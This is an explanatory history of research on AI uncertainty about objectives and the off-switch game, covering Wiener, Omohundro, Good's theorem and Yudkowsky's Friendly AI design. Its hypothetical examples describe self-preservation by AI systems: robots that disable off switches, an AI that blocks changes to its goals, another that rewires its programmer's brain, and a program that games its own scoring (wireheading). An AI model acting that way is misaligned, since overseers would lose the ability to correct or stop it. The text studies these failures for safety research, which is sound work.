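# Uncertainty about an AI's objective before the off-switch game: origins and precursors

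## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about its own objective?

AI researchers usually describe a machine as an agent with an objective. The designers specify the objective at the start, as a score to raise or a condition to bring about, and the machine picks the actions that serve it best. An AI that is uncertain about its objective has to pursue a goal it does not fully know, and it treats what people say and do as evidence about that goal. In 2016, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a small mathematical model, the off-switch game, to show that this uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

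The Berkeley group had two sets of predecessors. From 2001 onwards, a handful of writers on the risks of advanced AI proposed machines whose goal would refer to what their makers intended, whatever that turned out to be. Their proposals grew out of an older worry about whether people could stop a powerful machine once it was running. Other computer scientists, with more everyday aims, built assistants that guessed what a user was trying to do.

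### Turing and Wiener on stopping a machine

In *Can digital computers think?*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing said that machines might come to think better than people do. He said humans should then feel humbled as a species, even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned the off switch only as an example and did not ask whether it would work. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the passage on the first page of *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and make that question their subject.

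In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a reason why the switch might fail. People can stop a machine in time only if they know it needs stopping, and machines work faster than people can follow. Wiener warned that with a fast enough machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of the essay's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight from war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

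Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Writers on AI risk have quoted the line ever since, often without the condition about interference, but that condition matters here. The factory in the example does nothing to keep its owner from the controls and would stop if ordered to, but the order comes late. Almost fifty years passed before the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in detail why a machine might act to prevent such an order. Following his argument requires some vocabulary from decision theory.

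### Utility, probability and updating

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes and average over uncertain ones. For example, suppose a robot has to bring its owner coffee from one of two cafés. Hot coffee scores 10, lukewarm coffee 6 and no coffee 0. The far café is certainly open, but its coffee will be lukewarm by the time the robot gets home. The near café would provide hot coffee if it is open, and the robot initially thinks there is a ½ probability that it is. This initial probability is called the robot's prior. The robot compares the trips by their expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding the results. The expected utility is 6 for the far café and ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 for the near one, so the robot goes to the far café.

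On the way it meets someone carrying a steaming cup. Suppose the chance of such a meeting is 0.8 if the near café is open and 0.2 if it is closed, since the cup could have come from somewhere else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, now gives

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

as the probability that the near café is open. This revision is an update. The expected utility of the near café rises to 8, and the robot turns round. Its utility function has stayed the same throughout; only its belief about the café has moved.

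Omohundro gave a reason to expect future machines to work like this in a talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, which later appeared in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A theorem of economics holds that any agent whose choices do not fit some utility function and some set of probabilities can be exploited, so that it loses resources and gains nothing it values. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles. Omohundro expected that a machine that could rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws. The theorem does not prove this prediction, but most of the works in this history, both for and against, take the expected-utility agent as their model.

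### Why a fixed goal works against the off switch

Suppose there is a one in four chance that the owner will switch the coffee robot off before it gets home. The trip to the near café is then worth ¾ × 8 = 6 points, instead of the 8 it would be worth with no switch. If the robot's utility function counts only coffee, and disabling the switch carries a penalty of less than two points, the robot does better by disabling it. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival, and the same calculation applies to almost any goal that it can pursue only while running.

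*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, makes this argument. The standard illustration there and in the Memphis talk is a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once it is off, so actions that let someone turn it off score very low. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the four people who devised the off-switch game, made the same point for general readers in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), using a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The best-known form of the argument is a line on a slide in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

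The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), someone tries to alter the chess robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. The robot resists because the change would mean less chess. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains the reasoning with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The machine can judge which goal is better only by its present goal, and by that criterion a future full of thumbtacks is a failure.

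Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the machine for storing a different one. A very large utility function might take up so much memory that deleting the unused parts is worthwhile. And a machine in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge and letting its opponent see it, since this makes the threat believable. The third seems the most realistic, but none of them helps an owner who wants to correct a mistake.

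Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls members of early audiences who stood up, red in the face, to shout the argument down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report a common objection, that a machine has no reason to resist the off switch unless someone builds in an instinct for self-preservation. The arithmetic above answers that objection, but it does not show that every machine with a goal will resist. The machine must be able to foresee the results of its actions and interfere with the switch, and it must gain more than it loses by interfering. A chess program that represents only the board meets none of these conditions.

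When the conditions do hold, they matter most when an owner discovers that the goal was a poor imitation of the real purpose. The owner will want to stop the machine and change the goal, and a machine with a fixed goal has reason to prevent both. Such a machine treats a press of the switch like a power cut, as an event that interferes with making the coffee. The press gives it no information that is relevant under its utility function, which already fixes what matters. Every later proposal in this history addresses the assumption that the utility function is already settled.

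### The world, the utility function and the reference of the goal

The robot that did not know whether the café was open was uncertain about the state of the world. Designers of AI systems have handled this kind of uncertainty for decades, and it does not weaken the argument for the robot disabling its off switch.

An agent can also be unsure which utility function is the right one. Suppose a robot should bring whatever its owner wants, and it gives probability 0.7 to coffee and 0.3 to tea. The right drink scores 10 and the wrong one 0. Coffee then has an expected utility of 7 and tea of 3, so the robot brings coffee. A robot that was certain that coffee is worth 7 and tea 3 would do the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds generally in the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. The agent can replace its distribution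 over possible reward functions with their average and behave the same way. This is one reason why much of the field gave little attention to uncertainty about objectives. The equivalence depends on the agent being unable to learn more about what it should pursue. On the same slides as the coffee line, Russell notes that uncertainty about the objective starts to matter once the environment can provide more information about it, as human actions do.

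The remaining kind of doubt is about what the goal refers to. Suppose the owner craves coffee in the morning, but last night told the robot not to bring any, no matter what anyone said at breakfast. A robot tasked with bringing "what the owner wants" could have a perfect record of every craving and every instruction and still not know which of them the phrase refers to.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a thought experiment that helps to distinguish these. Someone writes a description of a set of values on paper and seals it in an envelope. An AI with roughly human intelligence then receives the final goal "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope". The AI has not read the description, but it can form hypotheses about what it contains, give them probabilities and act accordingly, and it has a reason to look for evidence. *Superintelligence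 21*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's discussion, compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what the friend needs, and so following your best guess while trying to find out more.

The goal here works as a pointer, specifying its content by referring to something outside the machine rather than by a fixed description. Doubt about the utility function then becomes largely doubt about an ordinary fact, what is written on the paper. Bostrom's version gives the agent one set of probabilities over possible worlds and another over which values are correct in each world. If the designers have settled exactly how the pointer works, each possible world has one correct set of values, and the agent is uncertain only about which world it is in. Doubt about reference remains when even a complete description of the world leaves the values open. For example, the writer of the note may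 have made a slip of the pen or changed their mind after sealing the envelope, and opening it would not settle whether the goal is what they wrote or what they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a Friendly AI addressed this problem, under the name external reference semantics, thirteen years before Bostrom's book.

A pointer also answers a puzzle about how a machine could learn its final goal. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) presents the puzzle as a dilemma and traces it to David Hume. If a machine revises its final goal for a reason, then the standard behind that reason was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes letting the machine reason towards overall coherence among its goals and beliefs. The envelope suggests a simpler answer, which is to accept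 the first half of the dilemma. The final goal never changes, and the machine learns what that goal requires.

The Berkeley group made the same choice in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but, as the group points out, nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. Their robot has one fixed objective, to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the human's reward function is.

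The envelope goal itself stays fixed, so Omohundro's argument applies to it. The agent has no reason to cling to its current guess about the paper, since a better guess serves the goal better, but it has a reason to stop anyone from replacing the goal, for example with the contents of another envelope. If the designers chose the wrong envelope, the old problem returns, because the agent has a reason to resist correction. Pointing an agent to human values is also much harder than pointing it to an envelope. Petersen calls it a mystery how anyone could specify in detail the criterion such an agent would use to tell right values from wrong ones.

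### The off-switch game and the road to it

The off-switch game reduces all this to a single decision. A robot has a plan but does not know whether it would be good or bad for a particular human. It can carry out the plan at once without giving the human a say, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to benefit the human, who has a better idea of whether the plan would help. A sensible human stops only bad plans, so a robot that is unsure of its plan's worth has a reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as a theorem.

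The main works on the way there, in order of date:

- 1960: Wiener warns about machines with the wrong purpose.
- 1966 and 1967: The decision theorist Ronald Howard and the statistician I. J. Good work out what information is worth to someone who has yet to choose.
- 1998 and 2000: Russell, and then Andrew Ng with Russell, set out inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that someone is pursuing from their behaviour.
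- 2001: Yudkowsky publishes the Friendly AI design.
- 2004: Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition, on which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further, where those wishes agree.
- 2007: Alan Fern and colleagues model an assistant that does not know its user's goal. A longer version follows in 2014.
- 2008: Omohundro argues that most goals give a machine reason to protect itself and its goal.
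- 2011: Daniel Dewey describes the value learner, an agent that holds probabilities over many utility functions and updates them on evidence.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings several of these proposals together.
- 2015: Nate Soares and colleagues pose the shutdown problem in formal terms, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, shows when an agent that learns its values has a motive to manipulate the learning.
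- 2016: The Berkeley group publishes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and then the off-switch game.
- 2017: Russell presents both models as parts of one programme, with the aim of AI that is provably beneficial.

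## Why would an agent that is unsure of its goal want to be corrected?

The robot that gave coffee a probability of 0.7 and tea 0.3 behaved like a robot that was certain, because it had no way to find out which drink its owner wanted. If it can ask someone, its uncertainty affects what it does. Decision theorists worked out the reason long before anyone applied it to off switches. They studied when it is worth learning something before choosing, and they called the expected gain from doing so the value of information.

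### One plan and one veto

Suppose a robot plans to clear out its owner's garage. It knows exactly what the garage contains, mostly boxes of old letters, but it does not know whether the owner cares about them. With probability 0.9 the owner would be glad of the space, and the plan is worth +10. With probability 0.1 the owner treasures the letters, and the plan is worth −100. Leaving the garage alone is worth 0 in either case. The expected utility of going ahead is

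0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

Doing nothing gives 0, and so does switching itself off. A robot that has to decide alone will therefore leave the garage as it is, even though the plan is probably a good one. Now suppose the robot can announce the plan and wait, and the owner will veto it only if it is bad. The expected utility of waiting is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The veto is worth 9 points to the robot because the owner switches it off only when going ahead would be worse. That gain is enough to make the robot want the veto, even if it has no respect for the owner's authority and no special attitude to being switched off. The coffee robot of the previous section, by contrast, lost points whenever someone switched it off.

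Waiting is also better for a robot that would otherwise act. If losing the letters scores −50 points instead of −100, clearing the garage averages +4, so a robot on its own would do it. Waiting for the owner still averages +9.

The gain comes from what the owner knows. Suppose the owner is away, and a neighbour who knows nothing about the letters tosses a coin to decide whether to stop the robot. The coin stops good and bad plans equally often, so waiting for it averages half of −1, or −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Whatever the odds of the toss, the average stays between −1 and 0, and it reaches 0 only if the neighbour always stops the robot. In the milder version, where the letters are worth 50, waiting for the coin halves the robot's expected score from 4 to 2, so that robot has a reason to disable the neighbour's switch, even though it has a reason to protect the owner's.

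### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone considering a bet on a horse can work out its chances from one fact, that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and many others about the race. According to the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct, each relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer the second. Good answered that a bettor who uses free evidence expects to do at least as well as one who ignores it.

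To follow the proof, label the possible facts i (here, what the owner wants), the possible answers k and the available acts j, and write u(i, j) for the utility of act j if fact i holds. After hearing answer k, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the act with the highest expected utility:

max over j of Σᵢ P(i | k) u(i, j).

Before asking, the agent does not know which answer it will get, so it weights each of these maxima by P(k), the probability of the answer. Bayes' rule makes P(k) × P(i | k) equal to P(i) × P(k | i). The expected utility of asking first is therefore

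Σₖ max over j of f(j, k), where f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(i) P(k | i) u(i, j).

The number f(j, k) is the amount that act j contributes to the agent's expected score through the cases in which it hears answer k. An agent that doesn't ask has to pick one act for all these cases together, and its expected utility is

max over j of Σₖ f(j, k).

The two expressions contain the same numbers and differ only in whether the agent chooses before or after adding up. For the garage, the numbers are:

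| Owner's answer | Clear the garage | Leave it alone | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allows the plan | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Vetoes the plan | 0.1 × (−100) = −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 0 | 9 |

A robot that chooses before asking must take one of the two middle columns, and the better one totals 0. A robot that asks first can take the better entry in each row, for a total of 9. In any such table, the best entry in a row is at least as large as the entry for any act fixed in advance, so the sum of the best entries is at least the total for any fixed act, including the best one. Dividing both totals by the number of rows shows that the same is true of the averages.

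The two sides are equal when one act is best, or tied for best, whatever the answer. This is why the robot gains nothing from seeing the neighbour's coin toss. Clearing the garage contributes −0.5 in both the heads row and the tails row, while leaving it alone contributes 0 in each, so the robot would leave it alone after either result.

The theorem is about expected value. True evidence can mislead an agent in a particular case, and the agent may regret having listened, but it still had reason to listen given what it believed at the time.

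### Ramsey's curve

Good was not the first to prove this. Torsell lists earlier versions by the statistician L. J. Savage in 1954 and the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. In one of Hosiasson's arguments, a better-informed bettor's total expected gain over a series of bets is at least as large as a less informed bettor's. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that were not published in his lifetime. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reconstructs Ramsey's argument, which uses a curve, in *The Value of Knowledge*.

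For the garage, the curve shows the expected utility of the robot's best act at each probability p that the plan is good. The curve is flat at 0 up to p = 10/11, or about 0.909, because the best act there is to do nothing. It then rises in a straight line to 10 at p = 1. The robot is at p = 0.9, just to the left of the bend. Evidence will move p up or down, but its possible later values, weighted by their chances, must average 0.9. The robot's expected utility after the evidence therefore lies on a straight line joining the points on the curve where it may land. Because the curve bends upwards, it never rises above such a line. With a perfectly informed owner, the robot lands at either p = 0, where the curve's height is 0, or p = 1, where it is 10. The line between those points has a height of 9 at p = 0.9.

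Ramsey also considered evidence that shifts the probability without settling the matter. In the note, the gain from such evidence is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant, because the agent can adjust its act by degrees and even a slight change of mind changes what it does. The robot has only two acts, so a weak hint can be relevant and still worthless. If the hint will move its probability to either 0.895 or 0.905, the robot leaves the garage alone in both cases.

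The value of the owner's veto also depends on how sure the robot is. It is the smaller of 10p, the robot's expected gain from waiting rather than doing nothing, and 100(1 − p), its expected gain from waiting rather than going ahead. It peaks where these are equal and falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. A robot that is 99.99% sure the owner does not care about the letters expects to gain only a hundredth of a point by waiting. The robot calculates this from its own beliefs, so the figure is just as small if the owner does treasure the letters, and a robot that is confident but wrong has almost no reason under the theorem to listen.

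### Better and worse informants

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much a message reduces uncertainty, regardless of what is at stake. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard argued that a measure useful to someone making a decision has to include the consequences as well as the probabilities. He pointed out that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense.

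*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of the value of information for people who are not indifferent to risk. The first is the increase in expected utility, and the second is the most a person should pay for the information, a measure the paper credits to Howard. Both give the same answer for the robot, because its score already includes everything it cares about. It should accept any delay or inconvenience that lowers its score by less than 9 points to hear from the owner.

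That figure is for one informant and one decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) looked for a ranking of informants that would hold for every decision. Following earlier work by three other mathematicians, he called one experiment more informative than another if, whatever the stakes, a decision maker can achieve with the first anything achievable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever adding noise to the first experiment's results reproduces those of the second. He also proved the converse for cases with only two possible states of the world, and settled the general case in a 1953 paper.

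By this standard, an owner who always knows what they want is a better informant than one who makes random slips, and both are better than the coin. For many other pairs, the order depends on what is at stake, so a robot has to know the stakes to choose whom to ask. Suppose one family member vetoes every bad plan but also half the good ones, while another allows every good plan but also half the bad ones. When the letters are worth 100, waiting for the cautious one gives 4.5 and waiting for the lenient one gives 4. When the letters are worth 50, the cautious one still gives 4.5 but the lenient one gives 6.5.

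Mistakes by the informant also expose a gap between taking advice and accepting a veto. Good's agent hears the evidence and then makes its own choice. A robot with an off switch may have no choice left once the owner has decided. Suppose the owner judges the plan correctly nine times in ten, whether it is good or bad. In the original example, waiting gives

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−100) = 7.1,

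which is still far better than 0. After a veto, the robot would put the chance that the plan is good at only one half, so it would want to stop anyway. Waiting remains worthwhile here as long as the owner is right more than about 53% of the time.

Now suppose the robot starts out 99% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead gives 8.9, while waiting for the same owner and obeying gives slightly less, 8.81. After a veto, this robot would still think the plan about 92% likely to be good, with an expected value of +0.83, and would prefer to carry on. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since the robot loses nothing by hearing the owner's opinion and then ignoring it. Obeying the veto lowers its expected score. The theorem therefore gives a machine a reason to listen to people, but to defer to them only where it expects to agree with them after hearing them.

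### Uncertainty with nothing to learn

The previous section reported that an agent with no chance to learn can replace its possible utility functions with their average. The proof takes one line. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the agent's probabilities for the utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, and let P(o | a) be the probability that act a leads to outcome o. The expected utility of the act is

Σₘ wₘ Σₒ P(o | a) Uₘ(o) = Σₒ P(o | a) [Σₘ wₘ Uₘ(o)].

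The bracket on the right is a single utility function, the weighted average of the candidates. The equation holds for every act, so an agent certain of this average function ranks its acts in the same order as the uncertain agent and makes the same choices. Uncertainty about goals needs no special treatment here because in Savage's theory, which Good used, an agent averages over possible states of the world, and a state can include which utility function is right.

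Replacing the possible objectives with their weighted average depends on the weights staying fixed. If the agent can observe something that bears on the weights before it acts, the average it uses will depend on what it observes, so no single function can stand in for the agent's uncertainty.

The milder version of the garage example shows what the agent loses by averaging too early. Suppose one robot gives the plan a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −50, while a second is certain that it is worth the average, +4. With nobody to ask, both clear the garage. If the well-informed owner is at home, the first robot waits for the owner's decision and expects 9 points. The second expects only 3.6, because it sees a one in ten chance that the owner will stop a plan worth 4 points. It will disable the switch if doing so lowers its score by less than 0.4 points, for the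 same reason as the coffee robot.

The second robot has no reason to listen because it is certain of its goal, while the first has a reason only if its owner is informed about the goal. This kind of deference requires both uncertainty and a source of evidence about the goal. If a designer makes a machine unsure of its goal but gives it nothing it would count as evidence, the machine will act on an average of the goals it considers possible.

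### Where the theorem stops holding

Skyrms, who defends Good's theorem, goes through its assumptions and gives a case in which each one fails. One assumption is that the information is free, meaning that nobody charges for it and that asking doesn't change the facts or the available acts. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he uses it up by lighting it to check. Similarly, if a robot asks its owner whether to shut off a leaking pipe and the owner takes an hour to answer, the pipe leaks in the meantime. The assumption fails in a more worrying way when a machine can influence the answer it gets, since it may then prefer a convenient answer to a true one.

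Even free information can be harmful if it never runs out. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more information at no cost and can put off its decision for as long as it likes. If it always chooses to learn more, it never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing after learning, and this agent never reaches the later choice.

The agent must also trust the way it will update. In one of Skyrms's examples, a prisoner expects a captor to implant a worm in their brain that will make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so the prisoner is better off without the experiment. Skyrms's condition for trust is that, supposing the agent will later give a claim a probability of x, it should give the claim a probability of x now. Ulysses does not meet this condition. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he still thinks they are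 dangerous, so he arranges not to hear the song or, failing that, to be unable to act on it.

When an agent meets this condition, the theorem requires very little else about how the evidence arrives. A robot could learn from an owner's hesitation or tone of voice, and not only from a clear statement that it then treats as certain, provided that it expects the resulting change in its beliefs to be an improvement. It has less reason to expect an improvement if it suspects that the owner is drunk or under someone else's influence, as in the case of the sirens.

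The agent also has to expect that it will choose well after seeing the evidence. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the act with the lowest expected utility, and so would do better to choose without seeing the evidence.

The theorem fails in some theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory, developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, rates an act by how good it would be to learn that you are doing it, and its adherents can rationally refuse free information. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor of people's choices has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to take a visible thousand dollars as well. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. If the predictor offers him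 a look inside first, he expects that after looking he would take the thousand as well, whatever he saw, and doing that is a sign that the closed box is empty. Looking would therefore be bad news, so he declines. The theorem does hold in causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they cause, as long as the evidence only informs the agent about the state of the world.

Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem also fails for agents without exact probabilities, under the plausible decision theories available for them. Such an agent might put the chance that the owner treasures the letters only somewhere between 5% and 30%, and its desires may be just as imprecise. A machine that holds a set of candidate utility functions without precise weights may therefore refuse free evidence about which one is right. Bradley and Steele note, however, that their result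 depends on a disputed question about how such agents should handle a sequence of choices. Sven Neth later turned doubts about whether machines would value learning into an objection to the off-switch theorem.

Finally, the informant's answers have to be reliable. In the robot's case the informant is the owner, who can be wrong about what they want or may not have decided. The calculation for an owner who errs one time in ten assumed that the robot knew the error rate. A robot will defer too much if it underestimates that rate and too little if it overestimates it. The theorem doesn't correct either mistake, because it takes the agent's beliefs about its informant as given.

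### Learning about one's own values

In all these examples the agent has a complete list of possibilities. The owner either treasures the letters or does not, and the robot knows what each would mean for its plan. But people who are unsure what they value often have not yet thought of the distinctions that will later matter to them. London and Mohseni (2025, revised 2026) extend value-of-information reasoning to this case.

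They model reflection as splitting a broadly described act into more specific ones. "Clear the garage" could mean either moving the letters to the attic or throwing them away. Suppose an agent has never considered the difference. It values clearing the garage at 4 and thinks it is equally likely to do it either way. It expects reflection to show that one way is worth 6 and the other 2, but it can't yet tell which. It gets 4 on average if it acts now, but if it reflects first, it can choose the better way and get 6.

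London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain from such reflection is positive under two main conditions. The agent must think the more specific acts might differ in value, and the value it now gives the broad act must equal the average value it expects to give the specific acts after reflecting. The best of several unequal numbers is always greater than their average, so the agent gains from being able to choose among the specific acts. Good's agent learns more about a fixed set of acts, whereas this agent discovers that what it had treated as one act is several.

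If each round of reflection uses resources and helps less than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the benefit of the next round outweighs the resources it uses. Reflection can sometimes also remove a conflict between values, so that the agent doesn't have to weigh them against each other. Someone torn between honesty and compassion over whether to give a friend bad news may think of a way to do it that is both more honest and more compassionate than any alternative. Two people bargaining over how to share something may find that they value its parts differently. Each can then take more of the parts they care about, and London and Mohseni show that both expect to gain, most of all when their priorities are opposite.

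London and Mohseni conclude that an agent, including an AI system, should treat its utility function as a provisional hypothesis and refine it before maximizing it. Their second condition plays the same role as Skyrms's requirement that an agent trust its future beliefs, and it limits the conclusion in a similar way. An agent does not meet the condition if it expects reflection, or the person advising it, to corrupt its values. An agent that is certain its values are already complete expects to gain nothing from reflecting, much as the robot that was sure its plan was worth 4 points had no use for its owner's opinion.

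## How did the 2001 Friendly AI design make a goal refer to something outside the machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky designed an AI that would treat its goals as provisional more than twenty years before London and Mohseni advised agents to treat their utility functions that way. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small non-profit where he worked, published the design in June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Friendly", with a capital, describes an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them.

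Yudkowsky wanted the design to keep working even if the AI improved itself far beyond the human level, so he refused to rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also assumed nobody could restrain it by force. Under those conditions, people can correct a mistake in the AI's goals only if the AI itself calculates that the correction is worth having.

### Certain ends and uncertain means

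The design divides goals into supergoals, which are the AI's ends, and subgoals, which are means to them. A subgoal is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to a supergoal.

Suppose an AI is certain of three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers try to remove G3. The AI judges the change by its present goals, so it expects all three to be fulfilled if it keeps G3 and only two if it doesn't. It therefore blocks the change, as Omohundro's chess robot resisted a change that would have led to less chess.

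Yudkowsky mentions an exception in a footnote. If an AI wants to grow and its owners threaten to destroy it unless it changes its goals, changing them may be rational. He adds that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it.

An AI has no such reason to cling to its subgoals. If it pursues a subgoal S1 only because it expects S1 to lead to G1, it can drop S1 and lose nothing when it learns that S1 does not help. It will also approve in advance of a rule to drop S1 if evidence turns up against S1, because it expects to see that evidence only if S1 is useless. Nor does it have a reason to exaggerate the merits of S1. If it thinks S1 has a 90% chance of leading to G1, changing that figure to 100% in its memory would only draw time and resources away from better ways of reaching G1.

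Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its supergoals in the same way. S1 can be a mistake because it is supposed to serve G1. In this design, the supergoals are also supposed to serve something, an outside standard called Friendliness. They are the AI's current hypotheses about that standard, so they can be wrong or incomplete. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. When the programmers ask such an AI to remove G3, it takes the request as evidence that G3 was never part of Friendliness. If that is so, working for G3 is at best a waste of effort.

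According to Alex_Altair's wiki summary in *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI starts to need this structure when it becomes able to resist changes to its supergoals, or to form the idea that it should protect them.

### "Love thy mommy and daddy"

Yudkowsky uses four short dialogues to illustrate what can go wrong. Each begins with a programmer telling an AI "Love thy mommy and daddy". The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who is horrified. The AI has a different goal system in each dialogue, which changes what happens next.

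In the first, the AI treats its interpretation as the goal. When the programmer protests that this isn't what "love" meant, the AI replies "So what?" It does not dispute the programmer's account of the instruction, but it carries on because changing its goal would mean fewer copies. An AI can therefore understand what people meant and still have no reason to act on it.

The programmers of the second AI have tried to fix this by adding a higher goal. The AI concludes that its real supergoal is to maximize the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. It gives up the copies at once, then proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The programmer objects that the things he is satisfied with matter, not the satisfaction itself. The AI sees that he is unhappy with the plan but expects the rewiring to fix that. His displeasure was useful as a sign of a mistake, but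 the patch made removing that sign the goal. For similar reasons, Yudkowsky rejects a supergoal of letting the programmers make alterations. An AI with that goal would value the alterations themselves, whether or not they corrected anything.

The third AI treats the programmer's words as an approximation to what a sane version of him would want. If he changes his mind, he has probably learned something, so his newer statements are more likely to be right. This AI therefore accepts the correction without trying to manipulate him. But it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking, because it did not wait to find out whether it needed correction.

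The fourth AI has a better integrated form of external reference semantics. Its programmers have also given it some ethical rules and had it simulate how it would have handled various mistakes. It still thinks it should probably turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But it remembers misunderstanding its goals before. It reasons that a ten-second delay is a much smaller loss than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks the programmer, who says no.

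This is the previous section's comparison between the loss from asking a question and the value of the answer. If the delay loses one point and the mistake would lose a million, a truthful answer is worth waiting for whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is greater than one in a million. The AI's best guess about its goal is as disastrous in the fourth dialogue as in the first, but in the fourth the AI avoids the disaster because it allows for being wrong and can ask someone who knows better.

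### What the AI takes itself to be pursuing

Yudkowsky explains these differences by how an AI represents its goal. An AI's memory might contain a concept called "Friendliness" whose content is a description, such as "fulfil requests and don't violate anyone's wishes". The AI might be trying to achieve whatever the concept contains, that particular description, or something in the outside world that the description approximates. Which of these it pursues affects how it responds when the description changes.

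| What the AI is trying to achieve | Replacing the description with an easier one | A correction from the programmers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever the concept contains | Counts as an easy success | Welcome only if it makes the goal easier |
| This particular description | Counts as a failure | Counts as a failure |
| The outside thing that the description approximates | Gets the AI no closer to it | Helps the AI to achieve it |

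An AI of the kind in the top row can succeed by deceiving itself. It considers replacing the content of the concept with something easier and predicts that it would then achieve whatever the concept contained. This failure, in which a sign of success replaces success itself, is called wireheading. Something like it had already happened in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko wrote its own rules and scored them by how useful they were. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat responded by preventing the rest of the program from modifying a small part of the code. Yudkowsky thought this would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not in the long run.

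Keeping the description fixed prevents this kind of cheating, because the AI judges every future by its current description and would see swapping that description as a failure. But it would also see the programmers improving the description as a failure, so it will resist both changes, like the AI with the three certain supergoals.

If the description only approximates an outside thing, the AI can tell these two changes apart. Yudkowsky compares this to an AI understanding, as it should, that it can change its concept of the sky from blue to green but the real sky will stay blue. If it edits its concept of a hot stove to make the stove cool, it will wrongly expect the stove to feel cool when touched. External reference semantics extends this distinction between a thought and its object to the AI's goal.

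Yudkowsky argues that a concept in ordinary use already refers to something outside the machine, and that the AI needs another concept only when it thinks about the first one as a concept. This is his reply to the objection that a machine trying to follow its concept of Friendliness to the real thing would only find more data in its own memory. In practice, the AI has to keep Friendliness, the evidence about it and its current description of it separate. It will usually judge its plans by the description, since it knows nothing else about Friendliness, but it will take into account that the description may be wrong.

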